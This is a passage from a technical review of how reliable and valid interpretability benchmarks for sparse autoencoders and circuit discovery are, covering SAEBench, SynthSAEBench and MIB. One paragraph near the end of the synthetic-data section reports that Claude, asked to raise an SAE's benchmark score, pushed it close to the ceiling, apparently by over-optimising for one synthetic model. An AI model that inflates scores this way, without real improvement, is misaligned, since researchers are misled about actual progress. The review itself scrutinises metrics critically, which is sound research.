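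Averaging over latents only removes errors that differ from latent to latent. The average simulation score for the same Pythia-160M SAE ranged from −0.124 to 0.522 across the five draws. With about 240 latents, independent errors would have moved it by only about 0.02. The five draws also ranked in the same order on both language models, so each draw must have raised or lowered most latents' scores together, and testing more latents would not fix that. This may have happened because each draw took passages from the same positions in every latent's list of top examples.

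The detection average can also change with the setup. On Apertus-8B, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.694 in the experiment on text collections and 0.617 in the experiment on describing models, although both appear to use the same text and describing model. That difference of 0.077 is almost as large as the 0.081 gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka on the same model.

Chanin changed only the seed within SAEBench's pipeline, so his threshold of 0.016 applies to comparisons between two SAEs scored with that pipeline. It does not apply to comparisons of scores from papers that used different text or different describing models. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* notes that a score based on a written explanation also depends on the quality of the explanation and the scoring, not just the latent's interpretability, and proposes measures that need no explanation.

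It is unclear how often a new pipeline would reverse a ranking of architectures. A change that raises every SAE's score by the same amount would not affect the order, and van der Ben and colleagues did not compare the architectures under several pipelines. They also used only one scoring model and one layer of each language model. A researcher can test a claim that one SAE beats another by scoring both with each combination of two text collections and two describing models, then checking whether the same SAE scores higher all four times.

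### How many training runs a claim needs

The easiest check on any claimed improvement is to compare the gap in scores with the smallest reliable difference for that metric. If the gap is smaller, the evidence so far doesn't show that either SAE is better. If it is larger, the researcher still has to rule out training noise by training each architecture from several seeds.

With three runs of each architecture, a difference between the averages counts as reliable if it is at least about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs. For RAVEL, this lowers the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.020, so Matryoshka's lead of 0.023 would count as reliable if it held up in the new runs.

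A simpler check is whether every run of one architecture beats every run of the other. If the two were equally good, this would happen by chance 10% of the time with three runs each and about 3% of the time with four. Each of Chanin's 300-million-token runs took about three hours on one H100 GPU, so four runs of each architecture would take about 24 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation. Supporting a general claim by repeating all 36 SAEs in the grid would take far more computing, so it makes sense to start with the settings where the two architectures are closest.

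## Testing SAE rankings against known features and random baselines

A metric can give repeatable scores without being valid, and researchers have tested the validity of SAE metrics in two ways. Some train SAEs on artificial data with known features, so they can check the latents directly. Others compare trained SAEs with SAEs that have some weights fixed at random values. These partly random SAEs should score badly if a metric rewards learning real features.

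### How SynthSAEBench works

The main artificial test dates from February 2026 and comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features, each of which is a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. For every artificial activation, a program chooses which features are active, draws a strength for each, and adds up their directions:

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the feature is inactive) and b is a constant. The SAE is trained on the activations without access to the directions.

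The program imitates several properties that real features probably have. The most common feature is active in about 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is. Two children of the same parent are never active together (an animal can be a dog or a bird, but not both). The program also adds weak random correlations among all the features, including those in the trees. On average, 34 features are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

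Two scores compare an SAE with the true features. MCC measures how well the SAE's dictionary matches them. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 when two directions are identical. F1 measures how accurately the latents fire, treating each one as a detector for the feature closest to it. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall R is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent activates.

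Both scores detect absorption. In the earlier example, the SAE with absorption has a pig latent with direction u + v instead of v. Its cosine similarity to the true pig feature is 0.71, so the MCC of the two latents is 0.85 instead of 1. The mammal latent fires only on mammal tokens but misses 20 of the 100, which gives it a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

### The ranking on known features

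The benchmark's documentation, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, gives exact scores for five architectures. Four are familiar from SAEBench. The fifth, Matching Pursuit, picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. These are the scores at an L0 of 25:

| Architecture | Dictionary match (MCC) | Correct firing (F1) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
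| Matryoshka | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.835 |
| ReLU | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.765 |

Matryoshka leads on both measures of feature recovery despite mediocre reconstruction. The standard deviation of MCC over five training runs was 0.003 or less for every architecture, so noise is not a concern.

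The size of the lead depends on L0, though. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK is slightly ahead of Matryoshka on MCC (0.753 against 0.746), and Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on F1 shrinks from 0.147 to 0.042. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's weakness at low L0 to dead latents. Users can choose the L0 that suits each architecture, so it is fairer to compare Matryoshka's 0.879 with the 0.824 that JumpReLU reaches at an L0 of 20. Matryoshka still wins clearly, but by less than half the margin in the table.

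The Matching Pursuit SAE explains the most variance but has the worst F1, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which makes features overlap more, its reconstruction improved while its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between features to rebuild the activation without finding the features.

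### Checking SAEBench's metrics

Known features also let researchers test the metrics. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering the same five architectures at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45, and wrote artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are active together. The combinations represent human concepts that don't correspond to a single feature. For TPP, four child features of one parent represent four professions, and for SCR, two features from different trees represent profession and gender.

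SAEs that recover the features better should score higher on a valid test. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each test's score and each of the two true scores.

| Test | Latents used or zeroed | With dictionary match | With correct firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
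| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks dictionary match fairly well, but it can't separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate on single features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with 10 latents has no relationship with dictionary match. As a control, Chanin repeated the test on features too rare for a 4,096-latent SAE to be expected to learn. TPP should have failed this control, but its correlation with dictionary match rose to +0.42.

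SCR's correlation changes sign with the number of latents zeroed. Even at 10 latents, where the correlation is highest, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for a single feature, so zeroing ten removes the unwanted feature along with nine others, some of which the classifier may need.

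Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. At 20 latents, SAEBench's headline setting, SCR's correlation with dictionary match was still positive. The failure at 500 may also be less relevant to real SAEs, because 500 latents are 12% of a 4,096-latent dictionary but less than 1% of a 65k one. Chanin reports that SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often or how strongly features fired. But he trained only five SAEs for each change, and with that few, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5.

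Differences in L0 also make the correlations harder to interpret. As L0 rises, dictionary match improves slightly or stays level, while correct firing gets worse for four of the five architectures. Any score that rises with L0 would therefore tend to correlate positively with dictionary match and negatively with correct firing. TPP with 500 latents fits this pattern, and TPP rises with L0 on real language models. So the correlations don't show how well each test ranks architectures at the same L0, which is the comparison most papers make.

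There are strong reasons to ignore TPP. SCR is weak evidence with 10 or 20 latents and should not count as evidence with 50 or more.

### Recounting Matryoshka's wins

Karvonen and colleagues count Matryoshka as best on five of eight metrics, including TPP and SCR. Dropping both, as Chanin recommends, changes their count to three of six, while dropping only TPP changes it to four of seven.

The remaining three wins have different problems:

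- Chanin did not audit absorption, and the Matryoshka design specifically targets it.
- RAVEL needs a real language model to edit, so nobody can check it on SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka's lead there was also small enough to come from a lucky training run.
- Sparse probing passed the validity test, but it is the metric on which Matryoshka is only "near best".

BatchTopK wins on loss recovered, and neither automated interpretability nor unlearning has a clear winner. If BatchTopK won both, it and Matryoshka would be tied at three wins each. Matryoshka's lead as a general-purpose architecture is therefore no longer robust to the choice of metrics, though its large advantage on absorption is unaffected. SynthSAEBench separately supports Matryoshka, because MCC and F1 measure recovery directly and do not rely on TPP or SCR.

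### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the metrics on real language models. The true features are unknown there, so they made SAEs that should be unable to learn them properly. They used three designs:

- Frozen Decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
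- Frozen Encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely decides which inputs activate a latent. The SAE still learns the decoder and the activation threshold.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens. The table shows averages over three training runs for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160.

| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
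|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The Soft-Frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, and that current metrics therefore cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

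Saying that the baselines match trained SAEs overstates the results, because no single baseline comes close on every metric and the paper's headline comparison uses different baselines for different metrics. In the paper's significance tests, across two language models, trained SAEs beat the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three runs each, a non-significant difference is poor evidence that two SAEs perform equally well.

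Another experiment by Chanin helps explain why some baselines do so well. He took a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that every latent had the wrong direction. He also made an SAE with random weights and the same L0.

| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
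| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, so an SAE with a trained encoder should do well on them even if its decoder is random. The relevant baseline for these metrics is therefore the Frozen Encoder. Trained SAEs beat it on sparse probing by 0.083 with one latent and 0.118 with five, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. RAVEL does use the decoder, and the Frozen Decoder's score of 0.554 on it is close to the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get.

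This is also a point in favour of SCR. Chanin rejects using it to rank good SAEs, but it correctly detected a broken one that sparse probing missed.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the hardest result to dismiss, because it matches the trained SAE's score on RAVEL. But its directions are not purely random. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which still allows a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the constraint makes a near-perfect match with any given feature practically impossible, but it leaves plenty of room for partial learning. When they raised the minimum to 0.95, the Soft-Frozen Decoder still scored 0.681 on RAVEL, much closer to the trained SAE than to the Frozen Decoder.

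The objection therefore weakens the claim that trained SAEs learn almost nothing, but not the warning about how to interpret scores. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the related problem that, when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while similarity between decoders is within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give.

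### Why small gaps mean less

The baselines matter most for comparisons between similar architectures. In the same experiment, the trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.721 and 0.704 on sparse probing with one latent. A JumpReLU SAE with a frozen random decoder scored 0.702. Replacing every learned decoder direction with a random one therefore lowered JumpReLU's score by only 0.002, so BatchTopK's lead of 0.017 on this metric is no evidence that it has learned better directions.

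On RAVEL, scores for the trained BatchTopK SAE had a standard deviation of 0.049 over the three runs, about five times the figure from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. If that much noise is typical, Matryoshka's lead of 0.023 on RAVEL is weak evidence that it is better. At layer 19, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen ones between 0.49 and 0.51. These are all close to the score for an edit with no effect, so RAVEL cannot rank the SAEs at that layer.

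Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside every new architecture, using the same data and settings, and comparing the gaps on each metric. A researcher can then compare the new architecture's lead with the gain from training. For sparse probing, the JumpReLU SAE beat its Frozen Encoder version by 0.069. BatchTopK's lead of 0.017 is about a quarter of that gain and smaller than the variation between training runs. A claim of better latents would be much more convincing if the lead were a large fraction of the gain and persisted across several runs.

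### The conflict over Matryoshka

Korznikov and colleagues also ran four architectures on SynthSAEBench and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion from its developers. TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. The table compares their results with Decode Research's at an L0 of 20.

| Architecture | MCC (Decode Research) | Variance explained | MMCS (Korznikov and colleagues) | Variance explained |
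|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | not tested | not tested | 0.644 | 0.897 |
| JumpReLU | 0.743 | 0.791 | 0.441 | 0.844 |
| BatchTopK | 0.753 | 0.789 | 0.322 | 0.799 |
| Matryoshka | 0.746 | 0.770 | 0.309 | 0.773 |

Part of the conflict disappears when the SAEs are compared at the same sparsity. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK is slightly ahead of Matryoshka in both sources. Matryoshka's first place on MCC comes from an L0 of 25, which Korznikov and colleagues did not try. TopK's placement cannot conflict with the original ranking either, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK.

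The recovery scores still look very different for SAEs that reconstruct almost equally well, such as the two BatchTopK SAEs. The scoring rules probably account for most of this. MCC with 4,096 latents averages over 4,096 pairs and ignores the other 12,288 features. MMCS, or mean maximum cosine similarity, appears to average over all 16,384 features, taking the closest latent for each. Suppose a BatchTopK SAE has an average similarity of 0.753 to a quarter of the features and only a chance similarity of about 0.13 to the rest. Its MMCS would be:

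0.25 × 0.753 + 0.75 × 0.13 ≈ 0.29

That is close to the reported 0.322. The same calculation for Matryoshka gives about 0.28, compared with the reported 0.309. An MCC of 0.75 and an MMCS of 0.3 could therefore correspond to nearly the same quality of recovery.

TopK's score of 0.644 requires another explanation, because under this rule even a dictionary that matched 4,096 features perfectly would score only about 0.35. Korznikov and colleagues probably used wider SAEs. They don't report the width or the number of training samples for this test. They say only that they kept the hyperparameters of an earlier experiment, in which the dictionary had one latent for every true feature. The same ratio here would mean 16,384 latents. TopK's variance explained was 0.897, higher than any result in Decode Research's tables, which also suggests a wider dictionary.

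If so, Decode Research's test measures how cleanly a small dictionary represents the features it has room for, while the test by Korznikov and colleagues measures how many features a large dictionary finds, including rare ones. Their earlier experiment, which used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, supports this reading. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three architectures recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

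Differences in training may also have hurt Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave it an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents separately in each nested dictionary, and found that this helped most at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues do not mention using one. Matryoshka also came last at their other setting, an L0 of 100 (0.375, against 0.825 for TopK). Dead latents are a less likely cause at that setting, but 100 is about three times the true number of active features and well outside the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested.

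The strongest remaining disagreement is about TopK, and it may not matter much for real models. TopK's frozen versions stayed competitive with the trained one on Gemma-2-2B, and Korznikov and colleagues themselves attribute its success on artificial data to the simplified setup. To settle the other disagreements, a researcher could train TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka at both 4,096 and 16,384 latents, with L0 values of 25 and 34, and report both scores for every SAE. A 4,096-latent SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one H100 GPU, so the experiment would need little compute.

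### Does synthetic data assume the answer?

SynthSAEBench builds every activation by adding up feature directions, so it assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which also motivates SAEs. If real language models represent some concepts as curves or other shapes that need several dimensions, an SAE could do well on the benchmark and badly on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and add that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of hierarchy and correlation to build in.

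They reply that the benchmark is a lower bound, because SAEs are designed for data of this kind and an architecture that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. This reply is convincing for some conclusions. Simple classifiers trained on the artificial activations with the correct answers reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached 0.88. The SAEs therefore failed to extract information that was available, and nonlinear features can't explain that failure.

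Tests against known features are less useful for ranking architectures. They can rule out an architecture that fails a minimum standard, but they can't establish that the one with the highest score would also win on a real model. Matryoshka's lead may depend on the feature hierarchy in the test data, since its nested dictionaries suit data with general and specific features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy, and Matryoshka kept its lead, but they did not report a version with no hierarchy. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with 3,200 features had no hierarchy, and Matryoshka recovered no more features than BatchTopK did. When features varied greatly in strength, the old ReLU design had the best dictionary match.

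Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that SynthSAEBench reproduces known results, such as Matryoshka's good performance on SAEBench despite its weaker reconstruction. This support is partly circular because Matryoshka's SAEBench result relied on the SCR and TPP metrics, and Chanin later used SynthSAEBench to argue that both are invalid.

Researchers can also over-optimise SAEs for a fixed artificial benchmark. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's developers asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve an SAE's score. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97, the level of the supervised classifiers, within another day. In a comment on the post, the developer suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for this one synthetic model, and plans a set of models with different properties. Researchers who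 want to claim an improvement on artificial data should also test on a varied set of models, including at least one without hierarchy.

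## How tasks, models and scores change MIB's circuit ranking

MIB's circuit track resembles the SuperGLUE study more closely than SAEBench does. Every circuit-discovery method gets the same kind of score on each combination of task and language model, or cell. Readers can therefore average different sets of cells and see whether the winner changes.

### The cells and the methods

Mueller and colleagues chose four tasks:

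- Indirect object identification (IOI): name the person who completes a sentence, as in the example with Mary and John.
- Arithmetic: add or subtract two numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA): answer a question about something the prompt has just stated, such as the colour of a box.
- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC): answer school science questions, with separate easy and challenge sets.

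The four ordinary language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth model, InterpBench, has a separate score. Small models fail at the harder tasks, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark focuses on cells where the model is at least 75% accurate. The published tables cover 11 cells: five for Llama, three for Gemma, two for Qwen and one for GPT-2. A plain average therefore gives Llama five times as much influence as GPT-2.

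Most of the methods give every edge a score, then build circuits from the edges with the highest scores:

- Edge activation patching applies counterfactual ablation to one edge at a time. It is slow because every edge needs its own run of the model.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate all of these changes at once.
- EAP-IG-inputs refines the estimate with integrated gradients, which means averaging the gradient over several steps between the original input and the counterfactual one.
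- EAP-IG-activations takes the steps between two values of a component's activation instead.
- NAP and NAP-IG are the node-level versions. They score whole components, and keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges.
- Information flow routes (IFR) score an edge by its share of what flows into the next component.
- Learned-mask methods, such as UGS, train a weight for each edge that determines whether it stays in the circuit.

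EAP estimates an edge's contribution as

contribution ≈ (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a is the activation on the original input, a′ is the activation on the counterfactual input, and m is the model's preference for the right answer. This works well if m changes in a straight line between a′ and a. Suppose instead that m rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat, and that a is 2 and a′ is 0. Swapping the activation would lower m by 1, but the slope at a = 2 is zero, so EAP would give the edge a score of 0. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so an integrated-gradients method would correctly give it 2 × 0.5 = 1.

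### How CPR and CMD weigh circuit size

Both circuit scores start from faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(N) is the full model's preference for the right answer, m(C) is its preference when everything outside the circuit has counterfactual activations, and m(∅) is its preference when the whole model does. If m(N) is 4, m(∅) is 0 and m(C) is 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

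Faithfulness can also exceed 1 because some components, such as the "negative name mover" heads that other researchers found in GPT-2, push the model away from the right answer. A circuit without them can prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. In the same example, a circuit with a preference of 8 would have a faithfulness of 2.

MIB measures faithfulness for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. The full model provides a tenth point, where faithfulness is always 1. CPR is the area under the resulting curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1:

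CPR = Σ wₖ fₖ

CMD = Σ wₖ |1 − fₖ|

The weights wₖ come from the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Each size's weight is half the distance between the sizes on either side of it, so the 50% circuit has a weight of (1.0 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. The smallest and largest sizes have only one neighbour, so their weight is half the distance to it.

| Circuit size | Weight |
|---|---|
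| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 |
| 1% | 0.0075 |
| 2% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

The sizes of 20%, 50% and 100% carry about 85% of the weight, and the four sizes up to 1% carry about 1.4%.

These weights explain the scores of a random circuit. A random selection of edges usually breaks the task, so faithfulness is close to 0 at every size below 100%. The full model has a weight of 0.25 and a faithfulness of 1, so it adds 0.25 to every method's CPR and nothing to its CMD. A random circuit therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75, which match the published scores for random circuits on GPT-2.

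Because of these weights, MIB's scores mostly reflect the faithfulness of circuits that keep a fifth or a half of the model. If two methods found perfectly faithful circuits at every size above 1%, but at 1% and below one method's circuits stayed perfect and the other's did nothing, their CMD scores would differ by only 0.014. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to study by hand should therefore compare faithfulness at the small sizes directly.

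### Three winners from one table

The next table gives the CMD scores that Arad and colleagues report for EAP and its two integrated-gradients forms. Lower scores are better, and all of them use counterfactual ablation.

| Cell | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
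| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| MCQA, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MCQA, Llama | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC easy, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC easy, Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC challenge, Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Each of the three methods has the best average on some reasonable set of cells:

| Cells in the average | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
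|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.075 | **0.068** | 0.095 |
| The five Llama cells | **0.080** | 0.096 | 0.162 |
| The other six | 0.072 | 0.045 | **0.038** |

A researcher might test only on Llama, since it is the most capable of the four models, and conclude that integrated gradients make EAP worse. Another might leave Llama out because an 8-billion-parameter model needs too much computing power, and conclude that EAP-IG-activations is the best of the three methods, even though it comes last by a wide margin on Llama.

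The choice of tasks has a similar effect. If ARC's two sets count as one task, the four tasks can form 15 benchmarks of one or more tasks. When the cells in each benchmark are averaged, EAP-IG-activations wins the four benchmarks that include IOI but not ARC, and EAP-IG-inputs wins the four that include both. EAP wins five of the seven benchmarks without IOI, and the other two are ties for first place.

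Even EAP-IG-inputs' first place overall depends on one cell, IOI with Qwen, where it scores 0.02 and EAP scores 0.15 (lower is better). Without that cell, EAP has the best average over the remaining ten, at 0.068 against 0.073 for EAP-IG-inputs. Removing any other single cell leaves EAP-IG-inputs in first place.

The scores are rounded to two decimals, so each could be off by up to 0.005, and the difference between two averages by up to 0.01. Rounding therefore can't reverse EAP's lead of 0.016 on Llama. The leads in the averages over all 11 cells and over the six smaller-model cells are about 0.007, so rounding could reverse them, but only if most of the errors were large and favored the same method.

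A more serious problem is that the MCQA test sets have only 50 questions each, compared with 1,000 for IOI. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025), EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.08 on the public MCQA questions with Qwen and 0.05 on the private ones. That difference is as large as the lead EAP-IG-activations has over EAP-IG-inputs in the same cell. Without that cell, the two methods are almost level on the other five (0.036 against 0.038).

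The available scores cannot support a general ranking of these three methods on CMD, and they do not show that each method is best for some set of tasks. The most reliable difference among them is probably that EAP-IG-activations does poorly on ARC with Llama, where the gaps are large and the test sets have hundreds of questions.

### Changing the score from CMD to CPR

EAP-IG-inputs has a higher CPR than plain EAP in all 11 cells, including the five Llama cells where EAP has the better average CMD. Its mean CPR on Llama is 1.23, against 0.80 for EAP.

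The largest reversal involves node-level methods. On MCQA, NAP-IG has a mean CPR of 1.45 over three language models, ahead of EAP-IG-inputs at 1.28, NAP at 1.18 and EAP at 1.11, but it is far behind on CMD. The table compares NAP-IG with EAP-IG-inputs, using MIB scores reprinted in *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) for Qwen and in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) for Llama.

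| MCQA | NAP-IG, CPR | EAP-IG-inputs, CPR | NAP-IG, CMD | EAP-IG-inputs, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Llama | 1.87 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

NAP-IG's lead on CPR comes from Llama. Without it, EAP-IG-inputs would have the higher mean on MCQA, at 1.40 against 1.24.

Faithfulness above 1 improves CPR but worsens CMD, which is one reason the two scores can disagree. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, and another method's circuits have the same faithfulness except at 20% and 50%, where it is 2. Those two sizes have a combined weight of 0.6, so the second method's CPR is 1.6 instead of 1.0, and its CMD is 0.6 instead of 0.

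CPR has no upper limit, and published values go well above 1. EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 on IOI with Gemma. The full model contributes only 0.25 of that, so faithfulness at the smaller circuit sizes must average almost 4. Cells with such high scores strongly affect a mean. EAP-IG-inputs leads EAP-IG-activations by 0.26 on mean CPR over all 11 cells, and the Gemma IOI cell alone accounts for about 40% of that lead.

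A method whose circuits copy the model closely can look mediocre on CPR. On IOI with GPT-2, UGS and EAP-IG-inputs both have a CMD of 0.03. UGS has a CPR of 0.97, close to the 1 that a perfect copy would get, while EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 1.85.

CPR and CMD also differ because MIB computes them on different circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR, which favours edges that help the model answer correctly, and by absolute value for CMD, so edges with strong negative effects can enter the circuit too.

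NAP-IG's scores on Llama confirm this. Its CPR of 1.87 means that faithfulness averages about 1.87 over the weighted sizes, so the average distance from 1 must be at least 0.87. CMD would be at least that high if it used the same circuits, but the published value is 0.33. Likewise, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI with Gemma, which no single series of circuits could achieve. Good scores on both metrics therefore don't mean that a method has found one circuit with both properties.

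Results from Nikankin and colleagues also show that a single change to a method can improve CPR but worsen CMD. They calculated edge scores on ten random resamples of the training data and removed edges whose scores were not consistently positive or negative. In validation tests, this raised CPR in all six cells they tried. On IOI with Qwen, CPR rose from 2.26 to 2.62, but CMD worsened from 0.025 to 0.285.

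BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task*, the call for entries to a 2025 contest based on MIB, presents CPR and CMD as complementary. Arad and colleagues match CPR to the goal of finding helpful components and CMD to the goal of explaining all of the model's behaviour on a task. This seems right, so a claim to have explained a model's behaviour should rest on CMD. Raising CPR from 1 to 3 doesn't improve such an explanation, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

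### Missing cells

Many methods have scores in only some of the 11 cells, because a method may be too slow or need too much memory for the larger models. Averages over different cells are not comparable, since some cells are much harder than others. The average CMD of EAP-IG-inputs is 0.068 over all 11 cells, but 0.047 without the two Llama ARC cells. A method with the same scores in the other nine cells, but none in those two, would appear to have about a third less error.

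Omitting those two cells also reorders the remaining methods. EAP-IG-activations moves from last of the three to first, with an average of 0.041, ahead of EAP-IG-inputs at 0.047 and EAP at 0.060.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* shows how this can affect a new method. The paper tests RelP, which replaces the gradient in EAP with a modified one. It treats certain nonlinear parts of the model as constants, so it needs no averaging over steps. The paper reports CMD on the five Llama cells:

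| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.080 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.084 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.096 |

The paper reports that RelP has the best score on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. This summarizes the individual scores fairly, but two of the three best scores are ties, and EAP has a slightly better mean. RelP's scores are averages over three runs, but they come from its best-performing variant.

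RelP beats EAP-IG-inputs on these five cells, which are the ones where EAP-IG-inputs does worst relative to EAP. To beat it over all 11 cells, RelP would need to average below 0.055 on the other six, where EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.045 and plain EAP averages 0.072. RelP's success on Llama therefore doesn't show whether it would beat EAP-IG-inputs overall. The comparison also lacks RelP's CPR.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 entries

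Three teams entered a total of eight methods in the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP contest. They had to submit results for IOI on GPT-2, IOI on Qwen and MCQA on Qwen.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and its two integrated-gradients forms. Their sequential ensemble uses the scores from EAP-IG-inputs to initialize edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

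Nikankin and colleagues kept the scores from EAP-IG but changed how edges are selected. They removed unstable edges, reserved a minimum share of each circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced the usual greedy selection with integer linear programming, which searches for the best-scoring connected set of edges. Brunello and colleagues' method, IPE, scores complete paths from the model's input to its output.

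The table shows average scores over the three required cells on the private test set. The baseline scores are from Mondorf and colleagues.

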